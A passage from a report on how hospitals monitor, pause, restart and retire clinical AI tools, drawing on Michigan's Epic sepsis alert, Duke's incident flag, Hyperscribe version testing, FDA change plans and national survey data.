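By convention the upper limit is three standard deviations above the expected number, so 40 + 3 × 6 = 58. If nothing has changed, the count will still exceed 58 by chance on about one day in 600. A hospital with 100 tools and one such chart for each would therefore get a false alarm roughly every six days.

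The lower limit is 40 − 18 = 22, and it should have a trigger too. A sudden drop in alerts may mean that a data feed has failed and the model is no longer receiving blood results, and nurses are unlikely to complain about fewer alerts.

The chart detects large changes quickly. If the share of patients with alerts rose to 15%, the count would pass 58 on more than half of all days, and a surge like Michigan's early in the pandemic would show up at once. A rise to 12% would take about two and a half weeks to detect on average. Feng and colleagues describe a more sensitive method, the cumulative sum chart, which adds up small daily excesses. With typical settings, it would detect the same rise in about a week.

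### Counting the same patient twice

The calculation is wrong if one patient can add several alerts to the count, which could easily happen with Epic's sepsis model because it produces a new score every 15 minutes. Suppose each of the 40 patients flagged on a normal day sets off four alerts, for a total of 160. Treating these as 160 independent events gives a standard deviation of about 13 and an upper limit of 198. But because the alerts come in fours, the true standard deviation is four times that of the patient count, or 4 × 6 = 24. A day with 50 flagged patients would produce 200 alerts and cross the limit, which will happen by chance about twice a month.

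In general, repeated counts multiply the variance by about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of counts per patient and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how alike one patient's counts are. Here m is 4 and ρ is 1, so the variance is four times as large and the standard deviation doubles. *A time-adjusted control chart for monitoring surgical outcome variations* uses a correction of this type because patients at the same hospital tend to resemble each other.

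Counting each patient once a day prevents repeat counts within a day, but someone who stays for a week with a high score still appears in seven daily counts. A large number of high-scoring patients admitted on Monday can therefore keep the total high until the weekend. That matters if the hospital also treats a run of high days as a warning. *Closing the Fluid Gap*, a project on intravenous fluids at three hospital sites, treated eight points in a row on one side of the average as a sign of real change. Its data varied more than the standard formula predicted, so the project team switched to a chart that adjusts its limits to the observed variation. For the sepsis alert, it may be simpler to count only the first alert of each patient's stay and calculate a new baseline for that measure.

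### Harms that take months to appear

An alert count can't show how many patients the tool missed. Suppose doctors use a model to help decide which patients with a small lung nodule can skip a follow-up scan. The model could clear the same number of patients every week for two years while missing more and more early cancers. To find that out, somebody has to check which cleared patients later developed cancer.

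Outcome measures are slow, so Feng and colleagues suggest pairing them with a quicker substitute. If a model predicts whether patients will survive 30 days, the hospital can also track how well it predicts survival to day five. The substitute only has to be good enough to start an investigation. For the sepsis alert, a nurse could review 20 sepsis cases a month and record whether the alert came before the first antibiotic.

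When treatment prevents the event a tool predicted, a useful warning can look like a false alarm. This can happen in a silent test, and the problem gets worse once staff act on the warnings. Feng and colleagues point out that the more effective the tool is, the faster its performance will appear to degrade. The cleanest solution is to withhold predictions for a random group of patients, but that raises ethical questions. Most hospitals will have to rely on reading charts and tracking what they wanted the tool to improve, such as time to treatment or deaths.

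A change in the patients doesn't prove that the tool has got worse. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed a model that predicts blood-culture results over 3,035 emergency visits. The share of patients admitted to hospital went outside its control limits, but the model's performance measures all stayed within theirs. A trigger based on admissions would have started an investigation that probably would have found nothing wrong. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue for separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for loss of performance. A hospital could reasonably set a shorter deadline for responding to a loss of performance.

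### Duke's safety reports

Some faults will first show up as an incident on a ward. Duke Health has added an AI flag to the system its staff already use to report patient safety events, so they don't have to learn a second form. The person reporting, usually a clinician or someone in patient relations, uses the flag to mark that an AI tool may have been involved.

In the process Joyce and colleagues describe, a clinical reviewer with AI expertise and a central monitor from the governance team join the hospital's normal review of the event. They work with the tool's clinical owner and model owner to find the cause. The clinical reviewer records how severe the event was, what caused it and what could have happened, even if somebody caught the error in time. The two owners then fix the problem. High-severity events go up to the leaders of AI governance.

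Complaints that aren't safety events, such as a confusing screen or a tool that seems to work worse for some patients, go to a separate inbox and a central repository. Dashboards show the leaders how often problems occur, how serious they are, and which tools and sites they involve. Twelve similar complaints from different wards could reveal a problem that a single complaint may not.

The process for escalating severe events is less specific than a good trigger. These events go to the leadership "as needed" and "in a timely fashion", so someone has to judge whether to escalate them and how soon. Joyce and colleagues don't give a number of days or say what happens to the tool in the meantime.

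A bigger weakness is that staff have to recognise that AI played a part. A doctor who finds a wrong dose in a note may blame a colleague rather than the AI. MedStar Health, another American system, has a similar option in its reporting system, and Raj Ratwani, who directs its human factors centre, calls it "a weak solution" in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). Staff also have to notice an error before they can report it. Ratwani described simulations in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, and 75% missed an error in the draft.

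*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) similarly concludes that, for generative AI, complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough by themselves. It proposes that developers track drift and that the organisations using the product check that it is safe in their own workflow.

A hospital can depend less on the flag by using its logs. Scout records every task with the user, the patient, the answer and the citations. After a serious incident, the safety office could look up which AI tools had produced something about the patient in the previous few days, whether or not the reporter thought of AI. If the developers find a fault, they can also use the logs to identify the users it may have affected.

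### Testing each new version: Hyperscribe

A language model's output is harder to put on a control chart because a note can be wrong in many ways. One solution is to keep a fixed set of cases and run every new version on them before release. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested Hyperscribe this way in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*. Hyperscribe, made by the electronic health record vendor Canvas Medical, listens to a consultation and turns it into text and structured entries in the patient's chart, such as a diagnosis or a prescription.

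The test set had 823 cases, of which 736 came from real consultations with 168 patients and 87 were synthetic. For each case, two clinicians separately read the transcript and the patient's history, picked the best and worst of several Hyperscribe notes, and wrote a scoring guide with weighted criteria. A language model then used each guide to score the notes in three runs. Shah and colleagues accepted a guide only if the lowest score for the clinician's best note was higher than the highest score for the worst. Twenty clinicians wrote the 1,646 guides used in the main test set.

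Seven versions each wrote ten notes per case, about 57,000 notes in all. The first four versions had median scores between 83% and 84%, despite new instructions, guardrails and a redesigned way of detecting what to record. The fifth used newer underlying models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and its median was 94.7%. The last two, which aimed mainly to cut costs, stayed at about that level.

The team's own engineering therefore barely changed the median, while a change of underlying model raised it by 11 points. A hospital can't count on every model change being an improvement. If its contract requires notice only of changes to the vendor's own software, it might not hear about a change of underlying model, which may have the larger effect.

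Canvas also collected 107 comments from clinicians using Hyperscribe with patients between September and December 2025. Error reports fell from 79% of comments in September to 30% in December, while positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. In one case, Hyperscribe had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The engineers rewrote the instructions to separate patient, clinician and family, and switched to speech software that was better at telling speakers apart. Complaints of that kind fell to two. Clinicians also reported faults that the fixed set of cases couldn't detect, such as being unable to stop a paused recording.

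These results call for caution, partly because Canvas paid for the work and its employees and contractors designed and ran it. The comments came from early adopters, and a falling share of complaints doesn't show how many errors occurred per consultation. Only 4.4% of the cases were high-acuity, so the test provides little evidence about intensive care. Even with the newer models, a quarter of the notes scored about 80% or less.

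The costs are encouraging, though. Writing the guides took 919 clinician hours, but a hospital or company that builds such a set writes them only once. Testing another version on the full set cost about $3,600 in computing. At the same rates, a hospital could build a 50-case set with about 56 clinician hours and test each new version of its scribe for roughly $220. Fifty cases would reveal only large changes, but that is still much better than discovering them in patients' charts.

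### Software updates and the FDA's change plans

The FDA may already have agreed to some future updates to a tool that counts as a medical device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can submit a plan for specific changes along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without a new submission. Plans are optional, and the changes must keep the device within its intended use.

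In a January 2025 webinar on an earlier version of the guidance, FDA staff gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows the company to make it faster as long as accuracy stays above a set level. The company retrains the model, makes it 20% faster, shows that it performs as well as before, and releases it. If the company wants to use the software with a different dose of the imaging drug, which the plan doesn't mention, it has to go back to the FDA.

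The plan determines whether the company needs the FDA's permission for an update, but neither the plan nor the original clearance establishes whether the software suits a particular hospital. A plan has to state whether each change will apply everywhere or only at certain sites, and whether it will happen automatically. These details matter to a committee because an update for every site can improve average performance while making results worse on one hospital's older scanners. An update made for one site has no track record elsewhere. If the software updates itself, the hospital may have no chance to test the new version first.

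The committee can save itself work by asking for the plan before signing the contract and sorting the listed changes into those it accepts with notice, such as faster processing, and those that need a local test first, such as use on a new group of patients. The contract should let the hospital stay on the old version until that test is finished. The FDA recommends that the company tell users what it has changed, how the device now performs, and what data it used. Reviewers can start from that information.

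A scribe or record summariser that isn't a device won't have such a plan, so the hospital has to write its own version into the contract. A hospital also shouldn't assume that a device maker is watching for drift. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found a post-deployment surveillance plan for only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools.

Corrections need testing as well. After clinicians found that Scout sometimes added up doses wrongly, its developers told it to copy medication details word for word and not to calculate doses. They made the change first in the task under test, then in the saved version, and finally in the instructions for every use of Scout. This staging would have limited the damage if the correction had caused a new problem.

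### Approval that expires

When approval is open-ended, a tool stays in use until someone, such as a worried nurse or an overworked analyst, collects enough evidence to persuade the committee to act. Setting an expiry date shifts that work to the clinical owner, who wants the tool and has access to its data, though the evidence may be the same. The owner has to show that the tool still works, or its use ends on that date.

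Expiry creates much more scheduled work. Duke manages more than 100 algorithms, according to Healthcare Innovation. Suppose a hospital has 100 algorithms, of which 20 are high-risk, 30 medium-risk and 50 low-risk, and each renewal takes six hours of staff time.

| Rule | Renewals a year | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended approval | 0 | 0 |
| Every tool expires after one year | 100 | 600 |
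| High-risk tools expire after one year, medium after two, low after three | About 52 | About 310 |

The zeros are misleading, because changes and triggers still prompt reviews under every rule. Open-ended approval also leaves old tools running. The hospital pays for their licences, investigates their false alarms and tests its other systems against them, though only a handful of people may use them. An expiry date would have required some organisations to explain why they kept Epic's first sepsis model for years after its successor came out.

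The best objection to expiring approvals is that a committee with 100 renewals a year will stop reading them. If it meets monthly, it will have eight or nine renewals at each meeting on top of the new proposals. A useful alert could also lapse because its owner was on holiday when the form was due, and a patient could be harmed as a result.

Both problems are manageable. The owner can get a reminder 90 days before the deadline. If the tool has had no new version, triggers or serious incidents, and still has users and both its owners, one reviewer can renew it from a single page. The full committee reviews all other cases, plus a small random sample of the single-page renewals to check that the pages are accurate. If staff couldn't work safely without the tool, it shouldn't switch off automatically when a deadline is missed, and a named executive should decide that day what to do.

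Renewing approval for a low-risk tool may not be worth six hours, even every three years. The committee could instead message the owner once a year to confirm that the tool is still in use and that its purpose and users haven't changed, which would take a few minutes. If nobody answers, the committee can probably remove the tool.

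## Halting a tool that is in use

An approval expires on a date known in advance, but a fault can appear at any time, and somebody may have to switch the tool off before anyone understands what went wrong. A health system needs two separate powers to deal with faults. The first is an emergency pause, which lets one named person on duty switch a tool off at once, without asking a committee. The second is a considered decision, in which a committee examines the evidence and then restricts, restores or retires the tool.

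If only the committee could stop a tool, a faulty one could keep running for weeks. Michigan Medicine's AI committee, for example, meets monthly, although it can schedule extra meetings. But if emergency pauses weren't reviewed, a tired supervisor who found a useful tool irritating could shut it off for good. The person who orders a pause therefore shouldn't be able to make it permanent, and the committee should have to take up the matter within a few days. If the committee misses that deadline, the tool should stay off and the chief medical officer should have to decide, so that a faulty tool doesn't come back on just because the committee didn't meet.

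Joyce and colleagues say that before a tool goes live, the deployment team should write plans for monitoring it and for pausing or disabling it. They leave each health system to choose who can order a tool paused or disabled.

### Michigan's sepsis alerts

In one of the best-documented halts, the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had reported that alerts had risen to levels that "felt untenable", according to Piatek in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The model alerted staff when an inpatient's score reached 6 out of 100, a threshold that the hospital operations committee had chosen from Epic's recommended range.

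*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hospital's clinical AI governing committee ordered the sepsis model switched off. Karandeep Singh, a co-author, headed the committee. According to the paper, the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which caused the model to raise spurious alerts. The paper doesn't report how many days passed between the first complaint and the switch-off, or whether anyone could have acted before the committee did.

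Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, measured how much the alerts had increased at Michigan and three other health systems. They counted at most one alert per patient per day and compared a week shortly before the first COVID-19 case with a week shortly after it.

| | Three weeks before the first case | Three weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
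| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | down 35% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | up 43% |
| Alerts per 100 patients | 9 | 21 | about 2.2 times as many |

Alerts per patient rose partly because the hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and those patients were less likely to set off alerts. If the cancellations had removed only patients without alerts, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have come to 14 per 100. The rest of the rise came from 410 additional alerts a day, which nurses had to answer during a pandemic.

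The study didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show that the additional alerts were false. The pause was still reasonable, because an alert is of little use if nobody has time to respond. Even a correct alert could have led staff to the wrong treatment, since many hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis.

Separate research then showed that the model had been inaccurate before the pandemic. Singh and other Michigan researchers tested it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and published the results in 2021. Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an area under the curve of 0.63, against the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Only 12% of the patients who set off an alert had sepsis, so staff had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case. Singh attributed the gap to how Epic had built the model. Epic had identified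 sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model had therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when.

Epic replied that each hospital must set its own balance between missed cases and false alarms, and that in real-time use the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed (Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). That is a benefit, but the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays in the study, about 38 for each of those 183 patients.

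In a later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found even worse performance. The model's area under the curve was 0.87 when they used every score up to the patient's discharge, but 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also removed scores from after clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment, it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

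None of these accounts reports what replaced the alerts in April 2020. Finlayson and colleagues wrote that the committee had decided to "decommission" the model. But according to Wong and colleagues' 2026 study, the first version was triggering alerts at Michigan again before the hospital switched to the second version in November 2024. By then, Michigan researchers had twice published evidence that the first version performed badly. The committee may have thought a weak alert was better than none, but it hasn't published its reasons for the restart or the evidence it required beforehand.

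Epic released the second version in November 2022. It uses the current international definition of sepsis, as the company explained in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. At Michigan, its area under the curve fell only from 0.82 to 0.80 when the researchers counted just the scores from before clinicians had recognised sepsis. About 13% of flagged patients had sepsis, almost the same share as in the 2021 study, but the new version caught 60% of cases, up from a third with the old one. The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the comparison is rough.

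### How much proof a pause needs

The person who orders an emergency pause can't wait for a study. A simple calculation shows how strong the suspicion has to be. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a silent test, that a good tool prevents two serious harms a month and a bad one causes five. If p is the probability that the tool is bad, leaving it on prevents an average of

2(1 − p) − 5p = 2 − 7p

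harms a month. Switching it off prevents none, so a pause is the better choice when p is above 2/7, or 29%. If the hospital has a fallback workflow that prevents one harm a month, a pause is better when 1 is greater than 2 − 7p, which means when p is above 1/7, or 14%. A good fallback therefore halves the suspicion needed to justify a pause.

Both figures are far below "more likely than not". A reasonable suspicion of serious harm should be enough to halt a tool, which is roughly the standard in the EU's duty to suspend. The person halting it shouldn't have to find the cause or get the department head's agreement first.

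A committee deciding whether to retire the tool should ask for more evidence. Its decision may last for years, and once the tool is off, the committee has time to find out whether p is closer to 5% or 95%. If it retired the tool when p was 29%, there would be a 71% chance that it was giving up years of benefit, when a two-week investigation might have settled the question.

A mistaken pause can also harm patients, and Michigan's figures allow a rough estimate of the harm. The 183 patients whom Epic mentioned came from about 45 weeks of admissions, or about four a week. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treating sepsis to a 4% increase in mortality. Suppose that these patients would have a 15% risk of dying if the alert brought their treatment forward by three hours.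 Without the alert, their risk would rise by about 12% of that, or 1.8 percentage points. A week's pause would then cause an average of about 0.07 deaths (4 × 0.018), or one death for every 14 weeks that the tool was off.

On these assumptions, a mistaken pause over a weekend would probably harm nobody, but one that the hospital forgot about for a year could lead to three or four deaths. The estimate is probably too high for Michigan, because it assumes that nurses would have acted on every alert. It would be too low for a hospital that had stopped other checks because it relied on the tool. In either case, the hospital should make it easy to order a pause and have a way to ensure that the pause isn't forgotten.

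### Ordering a pause and carrying it out

Anyone who works with a tool should be able to report a fault. The hospital should give the power to order a pause to a role that is always staffed, such as the nursing supervisor or the administrator on call. The clinical owner and the patient safety office can have it too. If only the clinical owner has it, nobody can pause the tool when that person is asleep or on holiday.

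The hospital also has to protect the people who order a pause. A supervisor who expects an angry call from the head of radiology will wait for more evidence. One way to prevent this is a written rule against disciplining anyone who orders a pause in good faith, even if the tool turns out to be working properly.

Staff reports matter because a nurse may notice a problem that a chart doesn't show. Finlayson and colleagues ask clinicians to flag predictions that don't match their own judgment, along with any change in patients or equipment that could explain the mismatch. Staff may stop reporting if nobody responds. Finlayson and colleagues want the AI governance team to make reporting easy and to tell the person that their concern has been noted and, where appropriate, acted on.

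An on-call IT analyst carries out the order to halt a tool. The analyst needs the right permissions and a page of instructions for each tool, because the engineer who installed it may have left. The instructions should cover where the software runs, how to turn it off, how to check that it is off, and which other systems use its output. A hospital could aim to halt a tool within 15 minutes and test this twice a year on a quiet evening.

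The safest way to halt a tool depends on whether it can act on its own. If it only shows alerts or scores, the analyst can hide them from clinicians while the model keeps running. This stops the interruptions and continues to produce data for the investigation. Michigan appears to have done this, since Kamran and colleagues had scores for patients admitted up to December 2020. An agent that can place orders or send messages could keep acting with nobody watching if its output were hidden, so the analyst should withdraw its access to the record system instead.

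Cutting the data feed is riskier, because a sepsis model that stops receiving blood results may keep displaying low scores that could reassure a doctor. The analyst also has to deal with output the tool has already produced, such as unsigned notes, queued messages and calls scheduled for the next morning. Staff can delete an unsigned note, but if a doctor has already signed a note with a wrong dose, somebody has to find and correct it.

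### Fallback workflows

The fallback workflow that the deployment team planned before go-live has to start at the same time as the pause. For the tools described so far, it might look like this:

| Tool | What staff do while it is off | What is likely to run short |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Nurses check vital signs every hour against a written rule | Nurses' time, especially at night |
| Collapsed-lung detector | Radiologists read X-rays from intensive care and the emergency department first | Radiologists' time for other scans |
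| Ambient scribe | Doctors type or dictate their notes | Appointments, because each one takes longer |
| Record summariser | Clinicians read the chart themselves | Time before ward rounds |
| Telephone agent | Nurses make the calls, starting with the most recent operations | Nurses, so some calls will be late |

Some fallbacks could continue for months, but others would exhaust the staff within days. The plan for halting a tool should specify how long the hospital can keep up the fallback and what it will do after that, such as hiring temporary nurses or cancelling some planned operations. Otherwise, pressure to restart the tool will grow every day, whatever the investigation finds.

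A fallback is also necessary when a tool fails by no longer producing alerts. If a broken data feed has stopped the sepsis alert, nurses who haven't heard about the fault will take the lack of alerts as a sign that their patients are fine. Announcing a pause is still useful, because it tells nurses that the absence of an alert no longer means anything and starts the hourly checks.

Staff can forget how to work without a tool, and newer staff may never have learned. A hospital can test this by switching the tool off for one announced afternoon a year, with the clinical owner on the ward and someone monitoring the alerts in the background. The drill also lets the hospital check whether nurses can find the written rule before a real shutdown.

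### Telling people and keeping the evidence

The clinicians who rely on the tool need to be told first that it is off, ideally through a message on the screen where its output used to appear. The message can be as short as "The sepsis alert is off. Check vital signs hourly." The analyst then notifies the clinical and technical owners, the committee's chair, the patient safety office and the vendor. If the tool may have harmed a patient, a clinician has to tell that patient or the family.

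Some outside bodies have to hear as well, and the deadlines can be short. In the Australian state of Victoria, the Victorian Department of Health's *Roles, Responsibilities and Escalation Pathways for AI in Victorian Public Health Services* (2026) sets out the following duties for public hospitals:

| What happened | Who must hear | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| A serious, unexpected incident caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm that needed life-sustaining care | Safer Care Victoria, the state's patient safety agency | Under that agency's own rules |
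| A significant IT incident, at the hospital or its outside provider | The department's incident management team | Within the hour |
| Any cybersecurity incident | The same team | As soon as the hospital detects or suspects it |
| A critical cyber incident that significantly affects the availability of a system | The Australian Cyber Security Centre | Within 12 hours |

A hospital that suspects an AI tool is an unregistered medical device should also contact the national device regulator, which then deals with the vendor. Hospitals don't have to report events that caused no serious harm, so another hospital with the same tool may not learn of a near miss. The document also leaves each hospital to decide who switches the tool off.

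Before anyone fixes or updates the tool, the hospital has to preserve the evidence. It should keep the patient's data as the tool received them, the tool's output, the version, the access logs and a picture of what the user saw. It should also record who ordered the pause and why, when the tool actually stopped running, and which patients it had scored or written about since the fault began. The hospital should do this quickly because a vendor that fixes the problem overnight may overwrite the version that caused it.

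The deployment team shouldn't lead the investigation, because it recommended the tool and may have caused the fault. The tool's two owners know the most about it, though, so they should answer questions and supply data. Someone from the patient safety office can lead, with a clinician and an analyst from outside the project.

### When the vendor controls the switch

Many tools run on the vendor's servers, and the hospital may be unable to turn them off without help. The general right to pause or disable a tool, which Liu and Liu want in contracts, is a good start. It won't help much at two in the morning if the vendor's support line opens at nine. A contract should also include:

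- a way for the hospital to block the tool's output or access from its own side without breaching the contract
- a telephone line that someone answers at all hours, and a time limit, such as 30 minutes, for the vendor to disable the tool
- the ability to disable one function or one site and leave the rest running
- immediate notice if the vendor switches the tool off itself or finds a serious fault at another hospital
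- a duty to preserve the logs and the version in use, and to answer the investigators' questions
- no restart and no replacement version without the hospital's written agreement
- no fees while the tool is off for safety reasons

The hospital's own block is the most valuable of these because it works even if the vendor disagrees or doesn't answer. Hospitals can easily overlook the need for notice when the vendor shuts down a tool. If the vendor stops a telephone agent on Friday and doesn't tell the hospital until Monday, patients who had eye surgery that week will miss the agent's calls, and no nurse will know to make them instead.

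The last term removes one reason for a vendor to resist an investigation and one for a hospital to rush it. A vendor will probably object that a hospital could use a "safety" pause to save money, so the contract can limit the free period to, say, 60 days. If a small hospital can't get all these terms from a large vendor, it should at least test whether its own IT staff can block the tool, and think hard before buying one that they can't.

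### What to show before a restart

The people who want a paused tool back should have to show that it is safe before the committee restores it. At a minimum, they should explain what went wrong, show that the correction works on the cases that failed, and report what happened to the patients the fault may have affected. If they can't find a cause, the committee can still restore the tool, but it should ask for stronger evidence that the problem has stopped.

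New local data are the most useful evidence. At Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, Dutta and colleagues ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently on 198,494 visits in 2024 before considering it for use in care. They tested it against three definitions of sepsis, checked weekly for drift and found none. At one threshold, the model caught 82% of cases, and clinicians would have had to evaluate about nine patients for each true case. Their model was new, but a hospital could test a paused one the same way.

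A restart test needn't take half a year. Michigan's hospital had 1,345 sepsis cases in four months, or about 78 a week. Under the formula given earlier for silent tests, measuring a sensitivity of about 60% to within ten percentage points requires 92 cases, which the hospital would see in a little over a week. Measuring it to within five points would require 369 cases, or almost five weeks. If the model has kept running in the background, some of those cases will already be in the data.

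Good results at another hospital aren't enough to show that a tool works locally, and neither is a fall in the number of alerts. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan IHPI, describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model's first version did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Michigan's alerts might well have fallen once ordinary surgical patients returned, but the model would have been no better at finding sepsis than it was in 2019.

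The committee can also restart a tool in only some settings. In the Boston test, the area under the curve for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A committee with those results could restart the alert in the emergency department, keep it off in intensive care, and ask for more evidence about the wards. The fallback should stay in place everywhere for the first few weeks, in case the fault comes back.

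### Planned retirement

A hospital can also remove a tool that works as intended because it no longer needs it. Liao and colleagues use "retirement" only for this kind of removal, and treat removal for errors or poor performance separately. They report that UW Health's committee had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one "non-deployment" across nine applications by August 2022. The non-deployment was a tool that performed too poorly in testing to be used with patients.

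One of the retired models predicted which days would be unusually busy in an emergency department, so managers could decide whether to call in another doctor. It was useful at first. Then the average number of patients rose and the hospital scheduled more doctors for every day, so it no longer needed the call-in shift or the model.

It is useful to distinguish retirement from removal for failure because the hospital has different work in each case. After a failure, staff have to find the patients whom the tool may have harmed. When a tool is no longer needed, they mostly have to make sure that nothing still depends on it. The two "successful retirements" therefore don't show how the committee handles a tool that goes wrong in use. Liao and colleagues don't report whether that had ever happened.

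At UW Health, the group responsible for each application keeps meeting after go-live, which is how the health system noticed that it no longer needed the model. In other hospitals, that group may disband once the tool is running, and the model would then keep producing forecasts that nobody reads.

A planned retirement can take weeks, so the hospital has time to announce a date, train staff in whatever replaces the tool, and hide the output for a trial period before deleting anything. The IT department should check whether other software uses the tool's scores, then close its data feeds and accounts, since an abandoned connection to patient records is a security risk. The hospital should keep the logs and the final version as long as a patient might still ask why the tool gave a particular answer. It also has to cancel the licence, or it may pay for another year.

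### Morbidity and mortality review for AI

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they review deaths and complications case by case to learn what to change. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, propose the same for failures and near misses involving clinical AI. They argue that monitoring can detect a fall in average performance but rarely shows why one patient nearly got the wrong drug.

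Their review has five steps: someone detects the event, a clinician fills in a short standard report, staff preserve the evidence, a group from several professions reviews the case, and the hospital tracks the corrective action to completion. The clinician reports what the tool produced, what a safe answer would have been, and what harm could have followed. Investigators add technical details such as the version, the settings and whether monitoring should have caught the problem. If the logs are missing, the reviewers still proceed and record the gap as a weakness to fix.

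The group then classifies the event by its trigger, mechanism, effect on care and corrective action. In one illustrative case, a doctor asks a language model about a refill for a new patient with rheumatoid arthritis. Her pill bottle says to take methotrexate daily, but the drug is normally taken weekly for this condition, and daily doses can kill. The model recommends the daily refill. The trigger is an incomplete medical history combined with a wrong label, the mechanism is the model's acceptance of the label, and the effect on care is a dangerous recommendation. The corrective actions include a pharmacist's review of high-risk refills and a fixed rule that checks how often the patient takes methotrexate.

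This method avoids a choice between blaming the doctor and blaming the model. It also leads to a repair that would still work if the vendor changed the model, because the methotrexate rule doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

The evidence for the proposal is limited so far. Mui and a co-author, Sanjay Basu, each classified five such cases and agreed on all 20 classifications. But they had helped to design the categories, and the cases were clear examples of known medication errors. Nobody has tested whether reviewers at other hospitals would agree on less clear cases, or whether the reviews prevent repeat failures. Like Duke's reporting flag, the method depends on somebody noticing that AI played a part.

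Mui and colleagues recognise that a review group without authority could only describe failures. They want the group to be independent of AI development and vendor relationships, and to report to the hospital's patient safety or quality committee. It would have explicit power to assign and track corrective actions across clinical departments, IT and vendors, and a defined threshold for taking a case to the hospital's leaders, the vendor or a regulator. This is more authority than many of the AI committees described earlier have over a live tool.

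The scheme doesn't include a power to pause a tool, but its corrective actions include restricting the tool's use in particular clinical settings. A hospital that adopts the scheme therefore has to decide whether the group's restriction binds a department that disagrees. A sensible arrangement would let the group's chair order an emergency pause and leave lasting restrictions and retirement to the AI committee. The committee would have to answer the group's recommendations in writing by a fixed date.

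## How common such oversight is, what it costs and how to judge it

Nobody knows how many American hospitals have a committee that can refuse a clinical AI tool, or a person on duty at night who can switch one off. National surveys cover whether hospitals test their tools and who is accountable for the testing, but not who can stop a tool.

### The 2024 hospital survey

The best national figures are in a federal analysis by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. It uses a survey that the American Hospital Association (AHA) ran between April and September 2024 and that the federal health department's technology policy office, where Chang and colleagues work, paid for. The AHA asked hospital chief executives to have the person who knew most about the hospital's IT respond, usually the chief information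 officer. Responses came from 2,253 non-federal acute care hospitals, a rate of 51%. The analysts weighted the answers to match the country's hospitals on size, ownership and other features, but this can't correct for the possibility that hospitals with good AI oversight were more likely to reply.

Of the hospitals that answered the question, 71% used predictive AI in their electronic records, meaning models that score or classify patients, such as a sepsis alert. Those hospitals reported the following checks:

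| Check, using the hospital's or health system's own data | Did it for at least a few models | Did it for most or all models | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

People usually quote the first column, which counts a hospital that has tested three of its forty models the same as one that has tested all forty. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* uses the same survey and gives a less favorable picture. It found that 47% of hospitals with predictive models did all three checks on most or all of them, while 33% did none of the three on most of their models.

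The survey also accepts data from anywhere in the health system. A hospital can truthfully report that it has evaluated its sepsis model if a sister hospital 200 miles away tested it, even though the two may need very different alert thresholds. The last column is also worrying, because if the chief information officer doesn't know whether anyone monitors the hospital's models, the results of any monitoring probably aren't reaching anyone who could act on them.

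However, the share of hospitals that checked most or all of their models for bias rose from 44% in 2023 to 57% in 2024.

### Accountable for evaluation

When asked who was accountable for evaluating these models, 66% of hospitals named a dedicated committee or task force, 60% named department leaders and 41% named IT staff. Hospitals could choose more than one of the five options, and 74% did, including 13% that chose all five.

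None of these answers shows that anyone can stop a tool. In the earlier collapsed-lung example, the hospital would tick "committee" whether the committee's vote kept the program off or the head of radiology ignored the vote and switched it on. Whoever is accountable for an evaluation has to produce one, but somebody else may decide what happens next.

Naming several accountable parties is also ambiguous. Chang and colleagues compare shared accountability to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check the same financial models. That works in a bank because each group has its own job. In a hospital where five groups are accountable, each may also have its own job, or each may assume that another is doing the testing.

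AHA's *2026 American Hospital Association Information Technology (IT) Survey* (2026) doesn't ask who can order a live AI tool switched off without anyone else's agreement. Adding that question would help a great deal. The new form had room for it, since it includes questions about AI agents and about whether hospitals routinely use algorithms for sepsis and collapsed lungs.

### Generative AI since then

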